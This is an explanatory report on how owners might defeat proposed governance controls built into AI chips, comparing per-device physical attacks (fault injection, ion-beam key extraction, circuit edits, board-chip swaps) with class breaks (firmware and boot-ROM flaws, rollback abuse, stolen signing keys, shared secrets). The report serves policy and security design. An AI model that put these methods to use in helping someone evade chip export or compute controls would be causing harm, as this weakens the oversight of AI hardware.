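# Class breaks and per-device attacks on hardware controls for AI chips

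## What is a class break, and why does it matter for controls built into AI chips?

A hardware governance mechanism is a feature built into or attached to an AI chip that limits, measures or reports the chip's use on behalf of someone other than its owner. Governments and researchers have proposed several, mainly for accelerators, the chips (such as Nvidia's H100) that do the large parallel calculations of AI. An owner may well want to defeat such a control, either through a per-device attack or a class break. In a per-device attack, the main work must be repeated on every chip, for example opening the package and altering the circuit inside. In a class break, the attacker finds one flaw or steals one key and can then defeat every chip of the same kind with little extra work. An owner of 50,000 accelerators would then need one laboratory job instead of 50,000.

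The term "class break" comes from general computer security. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Class Breaks* (2016), defined it as a vulnerability "that breaks not just one system, but an entire class of systems", and used door locks as an example. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and a burglar has to start again at the next door, even if the lock is the same model. With electronic hotel locks, a single design flaw may let an attacker make a card that opens every door. The attacker can also publish the software so that people with no skill can do the same. Schneier compared this to the difference, for an insurer, between burglaries, which affect scattered houses, and floods, which affect either the whole neighbourhood or nobody. The comparison is imperfect because attackers, unlike floods, study the defences.

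An attack is a class break if the difficult work does not have to be repeated for each device. A weakness that all devices share is not enough. A good burglar can pick any mechanical lock, but lock picking is not a class break because each lock must be picked separately. The attack does not have to be remote. If a technician must spend two minutes at each machine loading altered software, the attack is still a class break for practical purposes, because the difficult part was done only once.

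### What the controls are for

The most immediate use for controls built into AI chips, which stay with the chip wherever it goes, is export control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But neither exporters nor the Commerce Department can reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a 2024 report by Fist, Burga and Chilukuri for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report cites a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China.

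An earlier report, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), considered a longer-term use of on-chip controls in international agreements on AI training, which the parties could verify through the chips themselves. It also suggested that dependable controls could let governments replace some blanket export bans with narrower rules. Relying on the controls in this way would make a class break more serious. The failure of a lock that only supplements a ban removes one layer of defence, but if a regulator has allowed tens of thousands of chips into a country it doesn't fully trust because of the lock, one flaw could unlock all of them after delivery.

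Congress is considering a modest first step, the Chip Security Act, which was under negotiation in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported AI chips have some mechanism, such as location checks over the internet or on-site audits, for verifying whether anyone has diverted them. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, quotes a clause against reading the Act as requiring a kill switch. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled Nvidia's representatives saying in private that of course the company could do it, according to Newsroom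 America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

### Four proposed mechanisms

Under offline licensing, a chip needs a signed licence to compute. Each licence covers a set amount of work, after which the chip stops or slows down until the owner obtains another. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that Intel already sells processors with functions that customers unlock by licence.

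Location verification gives evidence of roughly where a chip is. Servers at known locations send the chip a message and time its signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that regulators could deploy this at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that it has shortcomings that earlier discussion had neglected.

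Usage metering measures a chip's arithmetic operations, clock cycles, memory traffic or energy use so that the owner can prove how much computing a training run took. The H100 already has such counters, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates them the weakest basis for metering against a hostile owner, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

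The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the most ambitious of the four. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces it as a general security system for AI chips, and a companion volume, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes the engineering. A separate guarantee processor monitors the accelerator's operation and checks it against agreed rules. The processor sits inside a protective enclosure that can permanently disable the accelerator if someone breaks in.

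Most of these controls do not yet exist in a form that could face a determined opponent. Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms and judged that software-based location checks are near-term, while on-chip metering and hardware off-switches still need research and development. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) likewise describes the enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals. There has been little to attack, so evidence about how these controls would fail has to come mostly from other locked devices.

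### One chip and its keys

The four proposals use the same few components, which are easiest to follow in a single chip. The example here is a hypothetical chip 17, one of 50,000 identical accelerators, with offline licensing switched on.

These controls rely on digital signatures, which use a matching pair of keys, one private and one public. Whoever holds the private key can sign messages, and anyone with the public key can check those signatures but not forge them. The chipmaker keeps the private key locked away on its own premises, and every chip holds the matching public key in permanent memory.

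When chip 17 powers up, it first runs its boot ROM, a small piece of code that is fixed in the silicon and cannot be updated. The boot ROM loads the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, and checks the maker's signature on it. The maker can usually update the firmware, but if an owner has altered even one bit of it, the check fails and the chip does not start. This process, called secure boot, does not by itself stop the chip from running old firmware with a known flaw, because that firmware still has a valid signature. Rollback protection prevents this with a one-way counter inside the chip. Once the maker has replaced version 7 with version 8 and advanced the counter, version 7 no longer starts.

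Once chip 17 is running genuine firmware, it checks for a licence. The regulator uses its own signing key to sign a short message that states the chip's number (17), the licence number (212) and how many operations are allowed. The firmware checks the signature and the chip's number, sets its meter, and allows computation to start.

So far chip 17 has checked other people's signatures. To prove anything about itself, it needs a device key, which is a private key that no other chip holds. The regulator keeps the matching public key on file. The regulator sends a random number, and chip 17 returns a signed reply, called an attestation, containing that number, its own identity and a digital fingerprint of its firmware. Without the random number, the owner could record one genuine reply and replay it indefinitely. Location verification uses much the same exchange but also times the reply.

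The H100 has working versions of much of this. Ansari, drawing on a report by the research organisation RAND, lists secure boot, attestation and keys fused into the chip at manufacture. CNAS adds that Nvidia's recent data-centre chips have rollback protection.

Whether an attack is a class break depends on which of these parts chip 17 shares with the other 49,999. The boot ROM and firmware are identical on every chip, so a flaw in either affects them all. The public keys are also identical, but they are not secret, so reading them doesn't help an attacker. The signing keys are not stored on any chip, but a thief who obtained one could approve firmware or licences for the whole run. Only the device key is unique to chip 17. An owner who extracts it can load it into another machine, leave that machine in an approved country to answer the location checks, and move chip 17 anywhere, but this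 defeats the control on only that one chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose to prevent this by recognising each chip from physical quirks of its hardware, which worked with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

### An owner who is also the attacker

Chip security normally protects the data of whoever owns or rents the machine from thieves, spies and other tenants of the same data centre. Hardware governance instead has to secure the chip against the owner or renter, because, as O'Gara and colleagues write, "the users themselves could be attackers". Existing products were designed to protect the user. The RAND report that Ansari quotes found that the H100's protections, which Nvidia designed for cloud computers with many tenants, "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

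An owner can study chips in a laboratory for years, in secret, and ruin a few dozen while learning, whereas a burglar may get only a few minutes at a door. Obsolescence sets some limit on this. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an accelerator has a working life of about three years, and if the maker fixes old flaws in each new generation, attackers have to start over. The limit is looser for a state that cannot buy the new generation, because it will keep using the old chips for as long as they are worth the electricity they use.

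Repair is also harder to ensure for governed chips than for phones. A phone's owner generally wants the update that fixes a flaw, but the owner of a governed chip may want to keep the flaw. CNAS proposes making the chip stop working unless it has current firmware and, where required, a current licence, so that owners must install the fix. This works well for many flaws but fails against the most important one, because an attacker who has removed the update and licence checks can no longer be forced to install the fix.

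How much an owner will spend on an attack depends on who the owner is. O'Gara and colleagues use three settings from earlier work. In the minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and fear being caught. In the covertly adversarial setting, they will spend a lot but still want to avoid being caught. In the openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and do not care who finds out. Inspections and tamper-evident seals, which show visible traces of interference, can deter covert attackers, but they do not help with a smuggled chip in a country that admits no inspectors. Ansari argues that even states could not plausibly afford to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time, and sees supply-chain sabotage, which can affect a whole production run, as the greater danger from them. If that is right, class breaks deserve most of a designer's attention, but this is a judgement about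 cost and needs figures to support it.

### How the cost of an attack should grow

Rohlf (2024), a commentary on the early RAND and CNAS proposals, sets out what a control must achieve. It compares the proposals to digital rights management, the copy protection on films and games, which also tries to restrain people who have the device in their hands. In Rohlf's view, defeating the control has to be very expensive, and the expense should "at best" (for the attacker) grow in proportion to the number of chips attacked, so breaking twice as many chips should cost at least twice as much.

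Rohlf compares two attacks. The first exploits a memory-safety flaw, a programming error that lets an attacker run code of their choosing. If every chip has the same flaw, the attack works on all of them and costs very little to carry out. The second requires the attacker to extract a unique key from each chip using custom hardware. The key comes from a physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives it from tiny accidental differences in manufacture. This attack could cost far more.

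A simple formula separates the two. Let F be the fixed cost of developing an attack and c the marginal cost of applying it to one more chip. Breaking N chips costs

C(N) = F + cN,

or F/N + c for each chip. In a class break c is close to zero, so the cost per chip keeps falling as N grows. A development budget of $50 million, to take a round number for illustration, comes to $1,000 a chip across 50,000 chips. In a per-device attack the cost per chip never drops below c, however many chips the attacker has.

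The formula also shows that linear growth is not enough, because c must be large too. At $20 a chip, the cost of an attack would grow linearly but deter nobody. Giving each chip a unique key does not by itself make c large, because a control's value depends on the cheapest way around it. If the chips all share firmware with a bug, an attacker will ignore the keys and exploit the bug, even if the keys themselves are perfect.

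Three questions remain: how much each kind of attack would cost a state that wants tens of thousands of working accelerators, which kind is more likely to succeed given how earlier locked devices have failed, and how far designers can change those answers by choosing what the chips have in common.

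## What does it take to defeat a single chip by physical attack?

The marginal cost of a per-device attack, c in the formula above, depends on how deep into the hardware the owner has to go. The easiest physical attacks leave the accelerator chip untouched and need little more than a soldering station. The hardest uses an ion beam to rewire the chip's circuits, and must do so without breaking the chip. Almost all the published figures come from small, cheap chips that researchers could afford to ruin, so they need adjusting before they apply to an accelerator.

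### Swapping a part on the board

An accelerator sits on a circuit board with many smaller chips. If a control depends on one of those chips, the owner can remove it and solder in a substitute that always gives the approved response. On the H100's board, for example, a separate security chip checks the firmware in flash memory. Jonathan H of TamperSec, a company that develops protective enclosures for AI hardware, suggested in a thread on the forum LessWrong that an attacker could replace this chip with a counterfeit. Nobody in the thread reports testing this. If it works, someone has to design the counterfeit once, and after that, swapping the chip on each board takes only ordinary repair skills. The main risk is heat damage to the board.

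An attacker can also add a part. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) covers a low-cost attack on secure enclaves, the protected areas in which processors handle confidential data. The attacker places a small piece of hardware between a memory chip and its slot on the motherboard. An H100's own memory has no such slot because it sits in the same package as the processor, but the server around it has ordinary memory modules.

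A check inside the main chip is much harder to reach. In *Part II*, the engineering volume of the flexHEG study, Petrie and Aarne (2025) accept that a guarantee processor added to a finished board may be easier to separate from the accelerator than one on the same piece of silicon, and they propose the protective enclosure to compensate. Moving everything onto the main chip also has drawbacks. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), leading AI chips have no dedicated hardware security module (a walled-off circuit for keys and checks), and tightening their security might mean delaying or replacing the whole chip.

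### Measuring power and emissions

A chip's power draw and radio emissions vary slightly with the data it is handling. An attacker who records the same calculation many times can work out a key piece by piece by comparing the recordings with what each possible value of a piece would produce. Ansari thinks commercial tools are enough for this. The method doesn't damage the chip, which matters to an owner who wants to keep using it, but it can only reveal secrets that the chip uses during the measurements.

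Measurement also helps with other attacks. Some chips insert random delays into their start-up code so that an attacker cannot predict when a security check will run. The security firm Hextree tested one such chip, the RP2350, and found that measurements could reveal the delays.

It is less clear how well this would work on an accelerator. Petrie and Aarne put the heat output of Nvidia's B200 at up to 1,200 watts, and that could easily mask the signal from one small security circuit. The signal would probably be easier to detect during start-up, before the main processors have any work to do.

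### Fault injection and the RP2350 challenge

Fault injection disturbs a running chip at the moment it makes a security decision. A dip in the supply voltage, a flash of laser light or an electromagnetic pulse can make the processor skip an instruction or misread a value. If the skipped instruction is the one that rejects unsigned firmware, the chip will run whatever firmware the owner has loaded. Many chips copy their security settings from permanent memory at startup, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) identifies this step as a common target.

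The best-documented trial involved the RP2350, a microcontroller (a small, cheap computer on one chip) that the British company Raspberry Pi released in August 2024. It has secure boot and circuits meant to detect voltage glitches. Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person who could read a secret from a locked chip within a month. Nobody did, and the company then doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Four entries succeeded, and it paid the full $20,000 for each. Hextree, working for Raspberry Pi outside the contest, found a fifth attack. The results below come from Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, and the fixes come from *Security through Transparency*, a later conference talk by the attackers, Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025).

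| Attacker | Method | Result | Fixed in chip revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Voltage fault in the memory that holds security settings | Turned disabled processor cores and debugging back on, then read the secret | A3 |
| Marius Muench | Voltage fault that skips one instruction | Ran unsigned code | A4 |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser pulse to the back of the chip | Ran unsigned firmware | A3 |
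| Hextree | Two electromagnetic pulses | Read and wrote protected memory | A3 |
| IOActive | Imaging with a focused ion beam | Read stored data directly from the silicon, but only as combined pairs of bits | None listed |

The glitch detectors caught many faults but did not stop any of these attacks. Muench and colleagues explain that the detectors were tuned for the chip's normal clock speed, while the start-up code Muench attacked ran from a slower clock. Hextree's pulses affected only a small area, so detectors elsewhere on the chip could miss them. Courdesses chose a laser to avoid triggering the detectors. Raspberry Pi later lowered its estimate of how well its detectors worked.

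It also lowered its estimate of what a laser attack costs. Commercial laser stations sell for up to $150,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking*, but effective tools exist for about $10,000. Two hackers planned to publish a design that anyone could build for about $500. Courdesses built a system from scratch on a limited budget. The need for skill and time was harder to reduce. Muench described several months of work with many dead ends, although most of that effort went into finding the weakness, which the next attacker would not have to repeat.

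Fault injection can damage the chip. Courdesses had to grind away part of the package to expose the silicon, and the chip still had to run afterwards. But a failed attempt sets the attacker back very little, because the RP2350's detectors only halt the chip and the attacker can restart it. The designer of a governed accelerator could make the hardware disable itself permanently when it detects a fault, but then a false alarm would destroy a law-abiding customer's accelerator.

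The fixes in the table apply to newly made chips. Users of older RP2350s can also block the attacks by Muench and Hextree by changing a setting, but the owner of a governed accelerator would not make such a change.

### Reading secrets out of the silicon

In the RP2350 challenge, the security company IOActive read the chip's memory without running the chip. The RP2350 stores keys in antifuses, tiny insulating layers that a high voltage can permanently puncture. A punctured antifuse represents 1 and an intact one represents 0. The punctures are too small to see with an ordinary electron microscope, and the memory's supplier advertised its contents as "virtually impossible to detect" by physical attack.

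Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, scanned the whole memory with a focused ion beam (FIB), which uses charged atoms to image, cut or deposit material on a chip. The beam charges the surface, and punctured memory cells leak the charge away, so they show up as bright spots. A known alternative was to cut out individual cells and examine each with a more powerful microscope. A commercial laboratory quoted the team slightly over $3,000 per specimen for this, and at that rate a 256-bit key would cost more than half a million dollars.

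Working out how the memory was arranged took two test chips and about three days. After that, reading a key took a day of preparation and a few hours on the machine. In a companion white paper, *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025), the same team more cautiously estimated that a skilled newcomer would need one to two weeks to develop the method, then one to two days per chip. A FIB costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory will rent one out for about $200 an hour, or two to three times that with a trained operator. A four-hour session with an operator would therefore cost $1,600 to $2,400, a tiny fraction of the older method's price.

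The technique reads cells in pairs and shows only whether at least one of the two is punctured. Zonenberg and colleagues expect this to be enough for many keys, because the other cell in the pair will often be blank. Storing each bit alongside its opposite defeats the basic version of the technique, since every pair then looks the same. The researchers tested only one memory design, made on a 40-nanometre process much coarser than an H100's, but they argue that the same physics applies to other designs and processes.

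A more serious problem for an accelerator's owner is that this attack destroys the chip. The team ground away the wiring above the memory and did not have to avoid damage elsewhere. If the owner of chip 17 did the same to steal its device key, there would be no working chip 17 left to smuggle out. A mistake would also be final, because no other chip holds that key. According to the white paper, a real attacker would probably buy several samples in case one breaks, but that would not help here. In one early test, a different preparation method turned every antifuse in the memory to 1, which erased the data. Destructive reading makes sense if the secret is also useful on other chips, or if the key is in a cheap separate chip that the owner is willing to lose.

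Reading a secret from a chip that still works is harder, but it has been possible since at least 2010. *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor* (Tarnovsky, February 2010) presented an attack on a security chip from the German company Infineon, part of a family used as Trusted Platform Modules, which hold encryption keys inside personal computers. A fine wire mesh covered the chip, and breaking the mesh's circuits would stop the chip from working. Tarnovsky used a focused ion beam (FIB) to build bridges around parts of the mesh, opened holes 3 micrometres across, and placed a tiny needle on the internal wires that carried unencrypted data.

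Tarnovsky's first success took six months, though Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, gives about nine. The same work would cost about $200,000 commercially, according to Redmondmag's *Black Hat* (2010), but once he had worked out the method, Tarnovsky could get into another chip in six or seven hours. According to IOActive's *Blackhat TPM Talk Follow-up* (2011), four of the six months went on problems common to all chips of that generation, such as powering a chip inside the FIB, and only about two on the Infineon chip itself. Much of the development work could therefore be reused against other manufacturers' products.

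Infineon responded that an attacker would be "just attacking one computer", as CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked* reported. That was a reasonable defence for a chip protecting one person's files, but it is weaker if one organisation owns all the chips and can put a trained team to work on them. At the University of Washington's recent commercial rate of $365 an hour for a FIB and staff, seven hours would cost about $2,600, much less than the price of an accelerator.

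Tarnovsky could also learn by breaking chips, because he had bought practice ones in bulk for pennies each. The mesh was a weak deterrent, and IOActive listed the lack of a penalty for opening it among the chip's weaknesses. But the chip's software contained traps, and Tarnovsky compared it to "a ticking time bomb".

### Editing the circuit

A FIB can also change what a chip does. An attacker could in principle cut one wire and connect another so that a licence check always passes, without needing a key or having to inject a fault again at each restart. The edit has to remove the control without breaking anything else on the chip.

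The attacker first has to know where on the chip to cut. *Hardware Security Evaluation of MAX 10 FPGA* (2019) judged that even a section of about 60,000 gates on a programmable 55-nanometre chip would be quite challenging to reverse-engineer. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. The attacker needs to understand only the part that enforces the control, which could be small, but still has to find it. Stolen design files would save much of this work, because the manufacturer already has perfect information about the layout (Vijayakumar, Patil and colleagues, *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware*, 2019).

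Access to a focused ion beam (FIB) machine is not much of an obstacle. *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017) found university FIBs for rent from $50, but warned that using one takes a lot of training and expertise. When an attacker ruins a chip, it is usually by hitting a neighbouring wire. Cutting a narrow, deep hole makes this less likely, and *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) reports that modern machines are precise to 5 nanometres, enough to work between or around the wires of a protective shield. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing security circuits right beside ones that the chip cannot work without, which can raise the risk again.

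### Would a circuit edit work on a modern accelerator?

In the LessWrong thread, Jonathan H estimated that a circuit edit would probably cost less than $1,000 per chip. He assumed that renting a focused ion beam (FIB) system costs $100 to $350 an hour, that each edit takes less than an hour, and that preparation takes about a day. His company develops enclosures to prevent this kind of attack, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

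The estimate of less than $1,000 is optimistic even on its own assumptions. The thread quotes $165 an hour for university staff, so eight hours of preparation would cost $1,320, excluding time on the focused ion beam. The total stays below $1,000 only if the attacker's own staff can do the preparation more cheaply, which a state could probably arrange.

A bigger weakness is the source of the one-day estimate for preparation. Jonathan H took it from the RP2350 antifuse paper, in which the preparation destroyed the chip. Another participant objected that the paper showed how to read a much simpler chip and had nothing to do with modifying a modern one. Jonathan H agreed that it only covered reading, but replied that edits use the same machine, so the cost should be similar. That reply is fair for rental prices, but it doesn't show that an accelerator would survive the preparation.

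The participants also disagreed about size. The objection, which came from an answer by Anthropic's chatbot Claude, was that the transistors in a 5-nanometre chip are too small and too deeply buried to edit without destroying them. Common gallium beams can make edits down to about 7 nanometres. But "5 nanometres" is a brand name for a manufacturing process, and the actual features are larger. Jonathan H put the smallest at 9 to 12 nanometres, also citing Claude, and added that helium beams can work at 1 to 2 nanometres for three to five times the price. (The thread places the H100 on a 3-nanometre process. It is actually made on an older one with slightly larger features, which if anything helps the attacker.)

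So feature size alone probably doesn't rule out an edit. The chatbot's answer also raised a problem that Jonathan H did not address: an ion beam damages the area around the point where it strikes, and the smaller the circuits, the larger that area is relative to them. A beam narrow enough to hit one wire could still harm the transistors next to it.

Jonathan H also argued that an attacker could come in through the back of the chip. Modern chips have 15 or more layers of wiring on the front, while the back is mostly bare silicon with the transistors just beneath it, and it almost never has any protection. Courdesses's laser attack on the RP2350 went in through the back, and the chip kept running. An accelerator attacked this way would also have to go back under a cooler that removes hundreds of watts and then run for weeks in a data centre. Chipmakers are starting to move power wiring to the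 back, which Jonathan H expected to make such attacks harder within two to six years.

One participant relayed the view of engineers with experience at Apple and Intel, who thought that changing a chip's logic without breaking it could be hard enough that even a state would try something else. Jonathan H partly agreed. They called the circuit edit the most advanced invasive attack they could think of, and said it would be simpler to read out a key or replace the security chip on the board.

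Settling this would require knowing the yield of a circuit edit on a current accelerator and its marginal cost, including preparation, reassembly and ruined chips. Nobody has published either number. Yield could easily matter more than machine time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* assumes an H100 costs $30,000. At that price, ruining one chip in ten would add $3,000 to the average cost of each attempt, three times Jonathan H's figure for the whole edit.

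A flexHEG enclosure would add an unknown amount to the cost of an attack. It might disable the accelerator with a surge of stored electricity or a small charge of heat-producing material. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and that the marginal cost per device is hard to estimate.

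## How can one flaw or one stolen key defeat every chip?

All the chips run the same firmware and need a common way to recognise a genuine licence, so an owner who finds ion beams too slow or too risky can attack these shared parts instead. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a deliberately minimal version of offline licensing in enough detail to show where the shared parts are. The chipmaker would deliver it as a firmware update, both to new chips and to ones already in use. Petrie estimated that this could happen within a year, compared with two to four years for a more secure version in hardware.

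### A licence check, step by step

Suppose chip 17 starts up with licence 212 in its memory. After secure boot, the firmware checks that:

1. the device number on the licence is 17;
2. the licence number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used;
3. the usage allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example);
4. the signature matches the regulator's public key.

If any check fails, the chip reports an error and does no computing until it receives a valid licence. If all four pass, it records the number 212 in memory that the owner cannot easily rewrite, adds the allowance to its meter and starts computing. The meter counts down with every clock cycle, and when it reaches zero the chip halts and checks for licence 213.

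Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, enough to run an H100 for roughly six days. Clock cycles are a crude measure of computing, but every AI chip can count them, and this design only has to switch chips on or off.

The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so secure boot stops an owner from replacing it. The whole scheme depends on secure boot, because anyone who can run altered firmware can delete the four checks.

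Several attacks on Petrie's list don't even require that. If owners can change a chip's device number, they can give thousands of chips the number 17 and run them all on one licence. If the chip records used licences in ordinary flash memory, an owner can copy the memory before using licence 212 and restore the copy each time the licence runs out. A program might also avoid the moments when the firmware checks the meter, or disable the halt. Once someone has worked out one of these software tricks, repeating it takes almost no effort. Tampering with the wires that feed the meter takes more work, because a technician would have to do it on each chip.

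Some defences have awkward side effects. Petrie would prefer to record used licences in eFuses, tiny links that a chip can burn through but never restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a three-year working life needs licences that last about 11 days, or longer if it has fewer fuses. An owner who has stockpiled long licences can keep computing for some time after the regulator stops issuing them. To counter stockpiling, Petrie would require proof, through attestation, that a chip has used its old licences before it gets new ones.

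Even if this logic is sound, six kinds of failure could still release every chip. Theft of a signing key has two rows because the maker's key and the regulator's key give a thief different powers.

| Failure | Needed once | Work on each chip | Could an update fix it on a chip that accepts updates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in signed firmware | The flaw and a working exploit | Load the flawed release and run the exploit | Yes |
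| Flaw in the boot ROM | The flaw and a way to trigger it | Trigger it, perhaps at every restart | No |
| Theft or misuse of the regulator's key | The key, or access to the system that uses it | Install a forged licence | Yes, by replacing the public key |
| Theft or misuse of the maker's key | The key, or one signed file from an insider | Load altered firmware | Only if the chip can retire the old key |
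| Shared secret | The secret, read from one chip | Install a forged licence | Only if the chip has a replacement |
| Failure of the signature algorithm | A practical way to calculate private keys | Load forged firmware or a forged licence | Not if the algorithm is in the boot ROM |
| Backdoor in the hardware | Access to design or production | Send the trigger | Rarely |

If the owner refuses updates, every answer in the last column is no, because withholding licences puts no pressure on an owner who no longer needs them.

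### Flaws in the firmware and the boot ROM

Programming mistakes are probably the most likely cause of a class break. Rohlf notes that the protected software on existing chips is usually written in C, a language in which memory-safety flaws are common. A state would probably extract the firmware from a chip and search it for such flaws. Rohlf also expects it to target the source code and the devices of the engineers who wrote it. He thinks that scrambling the firmware to make it harder to read would not guarantee its security.

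Rollback protection blocks a flawed firmware version only on chips that have installed the fix. Suppose the maker introduces licensing in version 8 of the firmware, and version 10 has a flaw that lets an owner skip the licence check. The maker fixes it in version 11 and advances the one-way counter on every chip that installs the fix, so those chips can never run version 10 again. But the counter only sets a minimum version. A chip whose counter is still at 8 accepts any genuine release from 8 upwards, including version 10, so its owner can install the flawed version on purpose, even years after the fix came out. Petrie points out that such a chip remains exploitable indefinitely.

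So an owner who hopes to escape the control has a reason to stay on the oldest version that works. Each new release could contain a mistake, and the owner needs only one. The regulator can refuse licences to chips that haven't advanced their counters, and those chips will then halt. But a halted chip still starts up and accepts signed firmware, so an owner could store 50,000 of them and wait for a bad release. Waiting is expensive, but it might suit a state that cannot buy newer chips.

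Chips sold before the maker introduced licensing have firmware with no licence check. Petrie suggests that the government could compel owners to install an update that adds one, or make the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. The warranty condition would not sway smugglers, who have no warranty to lose. On new chips, the maker can advance the counter at the factory, which blocks every older firmware release before the owner receives the chip.

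A flaw in the boot ROM should be rarer, because the code is short enough for engineers to examine closely. But it is much worse, because an attacker who takes control at that point can load anything. The flaw may also undermine attestation. If the boot ROM takes the digital fingerprint of the firmware, an attacker who controls the ROM may be able to report the genuine firmware's fingerprint while running a different version.

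How much work an attacker must do on each chip depends on the flaw. The attacker might only have to send malformed data over a cable, perhaps again at each restart. Another processor in the same server could do this automatically. If the attack also needs a well-timed voltage pulse, someone has to attach equipment to every board. In either case, the maker can fix the flaw only in chips it has not yet made. Raspberry Pi did this with new revisions of the RP2350, and makers of phones and game consoles have had to do the same.

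### Stolen keys and dishonest insiders

An attacker who steals the regulator's signing key can issue licences. Each licence names one chip, so 50,000 chips need 50,000 licences, but an ordinary computer can sign that many in minutes. The attacker also chooses how much use each licence allows, so unless the firmware enforces an upper limit, one forged licence could last for the rest of the chip's life.

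The regulator's key is hard to lock away because the regulator has to use it constantly. If licences last six days, a fleet of 50,000 chips needs more than 8,000 signatures a day. Nobody will review those one by one, so an automated system will have to sign any request that passes its checks. An intruder who controls that system can get licences signed by submitting requests, without stealing the key. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, which is one of several ways of managing keys that could limit the damage from a stolen key.

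If the regulator discovers the theft, the maker can put a new public key into the next firmware release. Owners who install it will need genuine licences again, but an owner who has the stolen key will keep the old firmware.

The maker's signing key is more valuable. Someone who steals it can sign firmware that has no licence check or that contains a different regulator's key. Rollback protection doesn't stop this, because the thief can give the forged release a higher version number than any the maker has used. The H100's product documentation, which Petrie quotes, lists "key revocation" among its security functions. That should let Nvidia retire a compromised key, but only on chips that receive the instruction.

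An insider may be able to do the same damage without stealing the key. Petrie mentions that an employee could add a backdoor to the firmware or produce a modified version. One signed file would be enough, because the chips' owner could copy it to every chip. The maker would have a better chance of containing this than a key theft. Once it found the file, it could block that version on all chips that still accept updates, whereas a thief with the key could quickly sign a replacement.

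### A secret that every chip holds

In Petrie's design, chip 17 contains nothing that would help an attacker forge licences for the other chips. But a designer who wanted a smaller and simpler circuit might use the same secret to create and check licences, in which case every chip would contain what an attacker needs to forge licences for all the others.

Reading a secret by a method that destroys the chip would then be worthwhile, because the owner loses chip 17 and frees the other 49,999. Even if the laboratory ruined 20 chips at $30,000 each while learning the method, the loss would be $12 per chip across the fleet. Laboratory time would add to the cost, and nobody has shown that the method works on an accelerator, but a state could pay for many failed attempts.

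After that, defeating each chip takes only a forged licence. If the maker fixed the secret in silicon, an update cannot change it. The designer could include spare secrets and use updates to switch the chips from one to the next, but if the spares are also identical on every chip, the laboratory may read them all in the same session.

### When the mathematics fails

A digital signature is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one in a practical amount of time. Every signature method relies on a mathematical problem that seems too hard to solve that quickly, but occasionally someone finds a faster solution. An attacker with such a solution could read the maker's public key from any chip, calculate the private key and sign firmware for the whole model. There would be no break-in for the maker to notice. Issuing a new key of the same type wouldn't help, because the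 attacker could repeat the calculation.

The same solution would also expose device keys that use the same method, if the attacker can get the matching public keys. Each chip would need a separate calculation, so if each calculation were expensive, an attacker would do better to pay for just one, on the maker's key.

This risk became less theoretical in late 2026, when two sets of findings came out within days of each other. One concerned lattice cryptography, which relies on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. It underlies ML-DSA, a US standard for signatures, and ML-KEM, a related standard for agreeing on encryption keys. Both are post-quantum, meaning they should withstand quantum computers. On 30 November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some problems about structured lattices, the more regular kind that these standards use.

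Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack does not currently threaten the standards. The attack would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break the smallest versions of ML-DSA and ML-KEM.

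Each of these lattices consists of a number of blocks of size n. If the number of blocks is fixed, the attack's running time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, which is far slower than exponential growth. Larger blocks would therefore add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. This affects ML-DSA and ML-KEM less because they keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks. CIRG still expects the attack to improve, and says the open question is whether improvements will make the standards easier to break. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards.

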